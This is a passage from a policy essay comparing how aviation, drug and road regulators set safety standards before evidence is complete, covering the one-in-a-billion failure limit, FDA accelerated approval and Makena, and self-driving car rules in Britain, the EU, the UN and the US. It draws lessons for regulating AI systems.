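This weakens the claim that a regulator must always wait for a system's own record. But for the 777, Boeing and the FAA could draw on years of investigated engine shutdowns on earlier twin-engine jets, and they understood the causes well enough to check whether a new design had removed them. A developer can test a new AI model against its predecessors' failures, but usually cannot trace a failure to a faulty part and show that the part is gone. Early ETOPS also relies more on the manufacturer's own analysis, and that kind of reliance went badly wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX.

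### Where "one in a billion" comes from

Aviation's most famous safety number has a different origin. A system failure that would normally destroy an aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to British regulators' work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, beginning in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

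1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems, so on Concorde such accidents should happen less than once per 10 million hours.
3. Checking the combined probability of every possible failure was impractical, so the regulators assumed that no more than 100 system failures could be catastrophic and gave each an equal share.

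The limit for each failure is therefore:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) × (1 ÷ 100) = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The accident record supplied the starting point, but the other two inputs were a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 possible catastrophic failures, each as likely as the limit allows, system failures alone would cause a severe accident every million hours, the same rate as all causes combined in the original record. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft have been acceptably safe in service, although it attributes that safety to the whole method of design and assessment, not to the limit alone.

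Nobody can confirm that a new aircraft meets the limit by observing it in service, because a fleet of 1,000, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 333 years to reach a billion hours. Manufacturers instead calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of parts. If two independent parts each fail once per 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Here too, a shared cause of failure can make the multiplied figure wrong, so the FAA requires a separate check for shared causes.

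The words still take priority over the number. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added verbal definitions of the permitted probabilities to the regulations, while the figures stayed in non-binding guidance:

| Worst effect of the failure | Permitted probability in words | Guideline per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major: for example, physical distress to passengers | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
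| Hazardous: for example, a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. A manufacturer that calculates a probability of one in a billion does not comply if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely. For evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of probability calculations, because too many factors affect an emergency.

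Verbal terms can also cause trouble. In two older sections of the regulations, "extremely remote" means what "extremely improbable" means today, so the FAA had to explain that its new definition does not apply there. But keeping verbal terms legally binding lets the regulator reject a design whose calculations look good but whose record does not. An AI regulator that adopts a numerical limit would have good reason to keep the same power.

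### Postponing the permanent rule

The FAA now has a special temporary regulation for *powered-lift* aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly like airplanes. They include many of the electric air taxis under development. The FAA's *Integration of Powered-Lift* (2024) contains this regulation, which took effect in January 2025 and lasts ten years, along with permanent rule changes. The temporary regulation covers how pilots qualify and how companies operate the aircraft. Existing law still covers how designs are certified.

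When the FAA issued the rule, no powered-lift aircraft had a civil type certificate, the approval of a design. The FAA wrote that it lacked the operational data to group the aircraft into classes, so pilots in command must qualify separately on each type. There were also no experienced civilian instructors, so the rule lets manufacturers' test pilots train the first instructors. Michael Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, said that ten years would give the agency a chance to look at flight data and make adjustments, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Releases Regulation For Powered-Lift Aircraft*. By February 2026, a docket list on frtracker.app showed a correction and an enforcement policy but no replacement rule.

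A fixed end date gives the FAA a deadline, which the 60-minute rule lacked. But it does not guarantee enough data, because the ten years started before any of these aircraft had entered civil service. If certification is slow, the FAA may have to write the permanent rule with only a few years of flight data. The requirement for 250,000 engine-hours guarantees that much experience but sets no deadline.

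Congress postponed the safety standard for commercial spaceflight. Since 2004, a federal law has barred the FAA, with a few exceptions, from proposing regulations to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft during launch and re-entry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. This "learning period", as the law calls it, was originally due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it repeatedly. When it was about to lapse in October 2023, Congress passed two stopgap extensions, SpaceNews reported, and in May 2024 it extended the period to January 2025. A defence bill then moved the end date to January 2028, where it remained in November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

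The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that before the latest extension, the FAA said the period did not need to continue and that both the agency and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. Major industry groups had argued for waiting until the industry was more mature, had a shared base of safety knowledge and had made more progress on voluntary standards. Their argument has some merit, since rules written around the first few spacecraft might fit later designs badly. But their conditions have no measurable end point, such as a number of flights, so supporters of an extension can make the same case each time the date approaches.

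Spaceflight companies also have different incentives from airlines under ETOPS. An airline had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport until it showed that its engines were reliable, so missing data kept the restriction in place. A spaceflight company is free of occupant-safety rules while the learning period lasts, so it has less reason to help gather safety data.

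## What happened when drugs were approved before the evidence was complete?

A drug company that can sell a medicine before proving that it works has less reason to prove it quickly. The United States has had this problem since 1992, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced *accelerated approval* in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. Accelerated approval gives people with serious illnesses and few other treatments early access to promising drugs. The approval is provisional, so the company still has to complete its evidence, and the legal test for drugs stays the same. More than 30 years of records show how often companies delivered the evidence they had promised and what the FDA did when the results were bad.

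### How accelerated approval works

A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. For accelerated approval it can use a *surrogate measure*, something researchers can measure earlier and expect to predict such a benefit. Common surrogates for cancer drugs are the share of patients whose tumours shrink and the time before the cancer grows. The process has four steps:

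1. The company tests the drug and measures its effect on the surrogate.
2. If the FDA judges that effect "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, it lets the company sell the drug.
3. The company runs a *confirmatory trial* to check whether patients do benefit.
4. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the permission to regular approval. If it fails, or the company neglects it, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

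Like an engine shutdown in the ETOPS programme, a surrogate comes long before the outcome that regulators care about. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, stress that a good surrogate must predict how treatment changes that outcome, not just correlate with it. Surrogates also predict benefits, not side effects. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues link the lack of any gain in survival to deaths caused by the treatment. The FDA withdrew its approval for that use in 2011.

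The European Union's version, *conditional marketing authorisation*, lasts one year at a time. Each year, the company must apply for renewal and report on its unfinished studies, and regulators reassess the drug's benefits and risks. Regulators can keep renewing the authorisation while a trial remains unfinished. An American accelerated approval has no expiry date and continues until the FDA or the company ends it.

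### How often the evidence arrived

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) tracks cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. It counts *indications* (uses of a drug for a particular disease and group of patients) because one drug can have several. Of the 129 indications, 46 had more than five years of follow-up. The table combines these results with a breakdown from *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty about cancer drugs' benefits* (Hayes, 2024).

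| Status by mid-2023 | Indications |
|---|---|
| Regular approval, with longer survival or better quality of life shown | 20 |
| Regular approval, with neither shown | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still under accelerated approval | 7 |

The FDA had converted almost two-thirds of the indications to regular approval, but fewer than half had a proven benefit for patients, because the FDA often accepts a surrogate in the confirmatory trial too. Of all 48 conversions in the study, including those for more recent drugs, 19 relied on longer survival. Nearly all the others relied on surrogates, and the FDA granted one despite a negative trial. The evidence may be getting weaker, since Hayes reports that none of the 28 conversions from 2013 to 2020 relied on tumour shrinkage, while seven of the 19 from 2021 to 2023 did.

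Some of the unproven drugs may still help. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that many trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which can hide a difference in survival. But the FDA is less likely to find out once it has converted a drug to regular approval. Cliff said in a press release that this makes it harder to get further trials finished on time and to withdraw the drug, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). A regulator would make the same mistake if it gave the pharmacy agent a permanent licence for passing a second round of laboratory tests.

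Precision AQ's broader count, *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, covers 291 approvals across all diseases up to December 2025, excluding vaccines and gene therapies. The FDA had converted 60% to regular approval, 14% had been withdrawn, and 26% were still pending. Of the 37 withdrawals with published details, 54% followed a confirmatory trial that did not confirm a benefit, and in another 27% nobody had run the trial. In June 2026, Tazverik lost its approval for two cancers after a safety signal in its confirmatory trial, according to IntuitionLabs.

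Many confirmatory trials were late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general, found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 had missed at least one original completion date, and four were between five and nearly 12 years overdue. Delays look more common when completed trials are included. HCPLive describes a study in which 54 of 100 trials completed or due by September 2021 were late.

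A long delay before full approval is also a warning that a drug's benefit may be small. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 cancer indications that eventually gained regular approval, and those with the largest benefits tended to gain it soonest. A company may be slow to finish a trial that it expects to go badly. But small benefits also take larger and longer trials to detect, so a late trial doesn't prove that the company acted in bad faith.

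### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already given birth prematurely. The FDA approved it on 3 February 2011, after a trial of about 400 women in which those who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial did not show that fewer babies died or fell ill, and it was not designed to measure that. The FDA judged that fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies, and required a second trial to check.

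The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women. It found no significant effect on babies' health or on the number of births before 35 weeks, so Makena had failed even on the measure that had justified its approval. *FDA pulls approval of only preterm birth drug*, in Becker's Hospital Review, dates the trial to 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval on 5 October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days later.

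The FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 to hold it. Witten's (2023) *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* describes a year of preparation that included disputes over documents. An expert committee then voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the available evidence did not show that the drug prevented premature birth. The withdrawal of Makena and its generic versions took effect on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023), more than 12 years after Makena was approved and 30 months after the withdrawal was proposed.

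Covis, which by then owned Makena, argued that the second trial had mostly enrolled women outside the United States, who were at lower risk. FDA staff looked for an effect in higher-risk groups and found none. Still, the dispute illustrates a problem with approving first and testing later. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients are less willing to join a trial in which they may get a placebo. The company may then have to recruit a different group of people, and anyone who dislikes the result can attribute it to that difference.

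### Who paid for the delay

Makena's manufacturer, Covis, could keep selling the drug during the dispute. The company repeatedly tried to keep it on the market while running more studies, Fortune (2023) reported. Women who took the drug risked side effects including blood clots and depression, according to *FDA withdraws approval of drug meant to prevent preterm births* (Foster, 2023).

Between 2018 and 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on accelerated-approval drugs with overdue trials, according to the inspector general's figures in AJMC (2025).

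*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of what patients received in return. It covers Medicare patients who used a cancer drug between its accelerated approval and the FDA's final decision, or the end of 2020 if there was no decision. The researchers combined insurance records with survival results from trials to model how much longer patients lived because they did not have to wait.

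About 179,000 patients got early access and gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. But only 45% received a drug for a use that had been shown to extend life, and 17% received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the gain. These figures leave out improvements in quality of life. They also depend on guesses about which disease each prescription was for, and when the disease was unclear, the researchers assumed the use with a survival benefit.

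If the FDA had made everyone wait, many of those years would have been lost. This is a serious argument for early access, including access to AI systems that could save lives. But it does not justify late trials, because finishing them sooner would have kept the early benefits and spared later patients the drugs that failed.

Some of the risks also became known only after approval. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that the FDA took safety action on 36 of 52 new cancer drugs, with half of the first actions coming more than 2.2 years after approval. Most of the actions added warnings to the label, and two were withdrawals. The study had no comparison group of drugs with regular approval, so it doesn't show how much of this was due to the early decision. A confirmatory trial usually has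 a monitoring board that can stop it if harms mount. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that patients who take the same drug on prescription have no such protection.

### What the 2022 reform changed

From 2014, FDA guidance called for companies to have confirmatory trials under way at approval, or at least to have agreed on a final plan with the agency. More than a year after approval, some companies still had no final plan or had enrolled no patients, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is “Underway”*. The withdrawal process was so slow that the FDA usually tried to persuade companies to withdraw drugs voluntarily, according to AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement*.

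In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which lets the FDA refuse approval until the confirmatory trial is under way, or set a deadline for starting it. FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) explains that the agency can also set enrolment targets and other milestones. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

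The FDA's power to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval matters most, because the company still needs the approval at that point, and afterwards the FDA has to rely on the company to produce the data. The ETOPS limits gave airlines a similar reason to produce data. But the FDA "may require" an early start and is not obliged to, as Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) emphasises. In September 2025 the agency approved Forzinity, a drug for a disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, although the company did not have to start enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial until early 2026.

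The early evidence is encouraging. Of 11 new drugs and biological products with accelerated approval in 2023, only a vaccine for a tropical disease lacked a confirmatory trial under way, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. FDA data on cancer drugs suggest that starting the trial before accelerated approval saves time. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that regular approval took an average of three years when the trial was already running and 4.9 years when it started later. The early start probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because companies with better drugs may also start their trials earlier.

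At least one withdrawal has also been faster. The FDA removed Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, seven months after proposing to do so, compared with 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena. These are the only three withdrawals that companies have contested. But the FDA was already acting more often before the reform. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 cancer indications withdrawn since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021.

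Even with a faster procedure, regulators can disagree about what the evidence means. BioWorld reported in September 2023 that while the FDA was trying to remove Pepaxto from the market, a European Medicines Agency committee supported wider use of the drug based on the same trial.

The FDA can also accept weak evidence. In the confirmatory trial of Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in children, patients who got the drug improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA still gave the drug regular approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that the company stop shipping it. Patients and parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA relented for those who could walk. A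 regulator would face similar pressure if it tried to remove an AI system that people had come to rely on.

### Approving changes to AI devices in advance

Makena was the same drug in 2023 as in 2011, but the software in an AI medical device may change several times a year. FDORA gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* for these devices. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks each could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

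This lets the company improve the device while keeping the changes within limits that the FDA has reviewed. But a successful test of an update doesn't establish how safe the device is in use. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, argues that the FDA's guidance on these plans recognises the need for continuing oversight but leaves open how to quantify safety over time. One measure Chakraborty proposes is *calibration error*, the gap between the risks that a system predicts and the risks that patients face:

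calibration error at time t = average of |predicted risk at t − actual risk at t|

Suppose a hospital's system predicts a 10% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for each of 100 patients. If ten of them develop it, the error for this group is zero. Then a new virus arrives, and 22 out of every 100 such patients develop sepsis. The system still predicts 10%, so the error is 12 percentage points. The system may still rank patients correctly from lowest to highest risk, so a test of its ranking could miss the problem.

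In a simulation of this kind, Chakraborty kept the ranking score at about 0.83 for a year while the calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12. The numbers are invented, but Chakraborty cites studies of real sepsis systems whose predictions became less accurate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A plan for changing the software may not catch this decline, because only the patients changed. Calibration error doesn't measure harm either, so to calculate a rate of harm, the hospital would also have to find out how many patients got worse because the system underestimated their risk.

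### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Accelerated approval deals with one drug at a time, so drug law offers little guidance on how to turn evidence into a limit for every product of the same kind. Confirmatory trials are also designed mainly to test whether a drug works, and they may be far too small to detect a rare harm even when they are large enough to detect a common benefit.

Drug regulators also rely on controlled trials. Many women who took Makena had healthy babies, but nobody could have known from their records alone whether the drug had helped. Researchers found out by comparing the drug with a placebo. An AI regulator could randomly assign the pharmacy agent to some pharmacies and not others, but only before nearly all of them had adopted it. In the study that HCPLive describes, confirmatory trials took a median of 3.5 years from approval. A company might replace the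 model behind its agent several times in that period, leaving the regulator with good evidence about a product no longer on sale.

The greatest difference is who accepts the risk. Accelerated approval is for people with serious illnesses and few alternatives. They can decide with a doctor whether to try a drug whose benefit is uncertain, and they are also the ones who may get better. Their consent is imperfect, since many may assume that an approved drug works, though the FDA now requires labels to describe the uncertainty.

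A patient whose prescription passes through the pharmacy agent may not know the agent exists, and already has a pharmacist who does the job well. Other AI systems endanger people who don't use them. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to share the road with it, so the case for early release has to be stronger than it is for a drug that a dying patient chooses to take.

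## How is road law handling self-driving cars?

The United States tried setting car safety standards in two stages under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which became law in September 1966. The act ordered the government to issue initial standards by 31 January 1967, drawing on existing ones, and "new and revised" standards a year later. Officials met the first deadline with 20 standards, taken largely from the government's rules for buying vehicles and from the engineering society SAE. Most of these applied only to cars built from 1 January 1968, so the revisions were due one month after the first cars had to comply, much too soon to learn from crashes.

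The improvements came one at a time instead. Head restraints became compulsory in January 1969. The government first proposed requiring airbags that same year, but after several reversals, Congress passed a law that covered all new cars only from the 1998 model year.

One obstacle was the Act's rule that every standard be "stated in objective terms". In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court considered a standard that used crash-test dummies to check whether airbags and similar restraints worked. The court held that a test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings, not opinion. The specifications for the dummy did not cover neck flexibility, so two dummies could both meet them and give different results. The court accepted that the government could require technology that carmakers had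 not yet perfected, but suspended the requirement until officials specified a better dummy.

Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that defeats and delays in court pushed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the scheme, away from writing standards and towards ordering recalls. A recall is easier to defend than a test for every future model because it relies on evidence of a defect in cars already on the road. Experience on the road still made cars safer, but it led more often to fixes for particular models than to changes in the general rule.

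### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has started with a standard that would probably fail the American test of objectivity. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a *statement of safety principles* that aims to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The transport secretary must pay particular attention to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely enough to be allowed on public roads.

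The wording is close to a test that British courts already apply to people. A driver commits the offence of careless driving by falling below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law of England and Wales and of Scotland, considered it alongside two alternatives. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains the draft statement, lists the three candidates:

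1. no more dangerous than a driver who is competent and careful
2. no more dangerous than a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
3. less dangerous, on the whole, than drivers are on average

The choice of test matters because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose all drivers together injure someone once per million miles, and careful and competent drivers do so once per 2 million. A self-driving car that injures someone once per 1.5 million miles would pass the test based on the average driver but fail the one based on a careful and competent driver.

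Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Law Commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful" as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

The Act would let ministers set a higher standard than this, but the draft, published in June 2026, requires only equivalence. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the international rules would delay the cars and their benefits. Some respondents thought the standard unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The department cites survey research by DG Cities that found a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

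The draft turns the standard into ten principles. In shortened form, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable
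8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it operates

Most of these describe conduct, which examiners can observe before a vehicle has any record. Members of the public in workshops for the department also described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than crash rates. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority similarly defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

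The department believes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. This prediction is plausible, but a car could pass every observed drive and still make a rare mistake that no examiner saw, as the pharmacy agent could in a trial.

The tenth principle also sets a demanding standard for companies that compare their vehicles with human drivers. The data should come from similar places and circumstances, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Police records can show how many crashes involved a drunk driver, but finding out how many miles sober and attentive people drove is much harder, and nobody can calculate their crash rate without that figure.

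### Why Britain declined to set a number

Respondents suggested numerical versions of the standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but the department left them out for several reasons.

Britain has no self-driving vehicles deployed at scale, and the department expects early pilots to be too small, in the short to medium term, to show with statistical confidence whether a vehicle meets a numerical limit. The benchmark is also weak because risk varies between types of road, official statistics may not include every collision, and problems with some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. The limit could also be set too high for any vehicle to meet. Collisions and casualties can be counted only after a vehicle is in use, so the transport secretary cannot know a new vehicle's crash rate when deciding whether to authorise it.

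These are good reasons to begin with a standard expressed in words. But the shortage of data should ease as the fleet grows, and the lag matters less for a vehicle that has been on the road for years. Better records of human driving would strengthen the benchmark, and the government could start collecting them now, while humans still do nearly all the driving.

A companion document, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Some respondents proposed almost exactly the two-stage design, in which officials would first check whether a company had followed good engineering and testing practice, then compare its vehicles with human drivers as data from use accumulated.

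The Act provides some of the means to do this. Each year the transport secretary must publish a report on how self-driving vehicles have performed, including whether they are consistent with the principles and whether the Act's two aims are being achieved. The department has not yet chosen which measures to use. It can demand data from companies and penalise those that break the rules.

But the draft has no rule for replacing the standard. It doesn't set an amount of driving after which ministers must consider a numerical limit, or specify any result that would oblige them to revise the principles. If an annual report showed that self-driving cars injure cyclists more often than careful drivers do, the standard would stay the same unless a minister chose to change it. Several respondents wanted a clear process for changing a vehicle's authorisation in response to problems found in use. This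 would help with a particular vehicle but wouldn't change the general standard.

The UK consultation on the draft statement of safety principles for automated vehicles closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) called the draft a strong and sensible foundation. When the consultation opened, the minister Simon Lightwood wrote that the government intended to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

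British data is slow to arrive. A separate permit for driverless taxi services became available in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service, which offers Wayve's cars on the Uber app, did not use it (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). The cars operate under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) expressed doubt that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex roads. The committee had also heard evidence of hesitant driving, unexpected manoeuvres and poor interactions with emergency services. Only driving in London can settle how the cars behave there, and so far they have done it with a person behind the wheel.

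### A European number in a footnote

The European Union has published a numerical limit, but manufacturers do not have to use it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, including shuttles that work in a defined area. It requires a vehicle to be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that the risk to occupants and other road users must not exceed that of a manually driven vehicle doing comparable work in comparable situations.

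To show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account any available accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of technology. In a footnote's example, based on EU accident data, an overall criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation "could be considered" when a system enters the market. A manufacturer may choose another measure if it can show that the result is no unreasonable risk.

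The figure means one death per 10 million hours. It comes from road accident data, but happens to equal the total allowance used to derive Concorde's one-in-a-billion limit.

An hourly limit also allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile. In 10 million hours, vehicles averaging 20 miles per hour travel 200 million miles, while those averaging 60 travel 600 million. A slow city shuttle could therefore cause three times as many deaths per mile as a motorway coach and still meet the limit. Deaths per mile would be more informative for a passenger choosing between two ways of making the same journey.

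The regulation is much firmer about conduct. Suppose another car cuts in front of an automated one. The *time to collision* is the gap between them divided by the speed at which it is closing. The automated car must avoid a crash if the time to collision is longer than:

closing speed ÷ (2 × braking rate) + time to start braking + half the time to reach full braking

For a car with belted passengers, the regulation assumes that braking takes 0.1 seconds to start and 0.3 seconds to reach its full force of 6 metres per second squared. If another car cuts in at a closing speed of 30 kilometres per hour, or about 8.3 metres per second, the self-driving car must avoid a collision when the time to impact is at least 8.3 ÷ 12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds, a gap of roughly 8 metres. If the gap is smaller, a crash may be unavoidable. The duty applies if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds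 before it cut in. At speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, the self-driving car must also not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at normal walking pace.

An engineer can check these limits with instruments on a test track, which is close to what the *Chrysler* court wanted. So a regulator can set numerical limits for some kinds of driving from the first day, before there is a crash record, even if it cannot yet set one for deaths. But track tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

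The EU also limits the number of vehicles after approval. Under its small-series scheme, companies can register no more than 1,500 of one type each year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to lifting that limit, but only for vehicles that park themselves, and it left the footnote unchanged. The limit restricts both the damage a bad design can do and the amount of evidence collected. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for 3,000 hours a year, they would need more than two years to reach the 10 million hours in which the criterion allows one death.

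### The UN regulations and American law

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide regulations for automated driving systems, two documents with the same technical basis. One is a UN Regulation, number 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which binds the countries that apply it and lets them recognise one another's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, a template that each country decides whether to adopt. China, Japan, Britain and the United States were among the countries that voted for the template, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

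As in Britain, the general standard is that a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer argues in a safety case that its system meets this standard, using evidence from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. An authority or an appointed assessor reviews the argument. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must also have a safety management system, monitor their vehicles in use and report significant safety events. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that vehicles must carry equipment that records safety data.

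Authorities can use the reports on cars in use to check whether a safety case was right. If a manufacturer argued that its cars would give way to ambulances and they repeatedly fail to, the reports should reveal it. But the UN standard, like the British draft, relies on assessors to judge from the evidence how a car compares with a hypothetical driver, so two assessors could disagree about the same car.

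Even the basic terms are unsettled. In May, experts considered a proposal to count animals as road users. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. The forum extended the working group for three years. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. The British government expected the binding regulation to take effect in early 2027, but UN News reported that it would do so about a month after adoption.

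The United States voted for the template but has no federal safety standard for automated driving. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a design before sale. Before the vote, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked the public whether the template conflicted with existing federal standards. Countries that vote for a template are expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of it, but they can decline if they explain why.

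The 1966 Act is likely to make it difficult for NHTSA to require a safety case. The *Chrysler* court ruled that compliance with a federal standard cannot depend on opinion, and a safety case depends on an assessor's opinion of an argument. NHTSA could adopt the parts that instruments can measure, but a new statute would give it a stronger legal basis for requiring the whole case.

Congress has considered a law on self-driving cars for nearly a decade. The House passed a SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not. A 2026 House bill of the same name would require companies to prepare a safety case. It would also raise the number of vehicles a manufacturer can sell each year under an exemption from the ordinary standards, which is now 2,500. The exemption matters to companies that want to build cars without steering wheels, because some of the standards were written for cars with human drivers.

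NHTSA has also begun work on rules to adapt those standards to cars without manual controls. These rules would remove obstacles such as requirements for equipment that only a human driver needs, but would not set a standard for how well a computer must drive. To address driving performance, the agency is revising its voluntary 2017 guidance chapter by chapter, with a year for comments, according to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. For now, state permits, federal recalls and the courts are the main controls on companies in the United States. These companies also drive far more miles without a human at the wheel than any company in Europe, so much of the evidence that other countries need has come from the United States, even though it has no federal standard for how well these cars must drive.

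### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of that evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

Waymo's published studies compare how often its driverless cars crash with how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Researchers count the crashes involving Waymo's cars with nobody at the wheel, whoever was at fault. They estimate the human rate using police reports and estimates of total mileage, then raise it because many minor injuries are never reported to the police. They also adjust it for where Waymo drives, because a mile in a busy city centre is more dangerous than a mile in a quiet suburb.

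An earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The Department for Transport cites this result and a separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers. Insurance claims do not depend on police reports, so the agreement between the studies makes it less likely that poor police records explain the difference from human drivers. Waymo supplied data for both studies, and a later section discusses who should produce such research.

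The human figure is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, and British law sets a higher standard than that. But if careful and competent drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate, at 18% of the average, would still be 64% lower than theirs. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need to crash at less than a fifth of the average rate.

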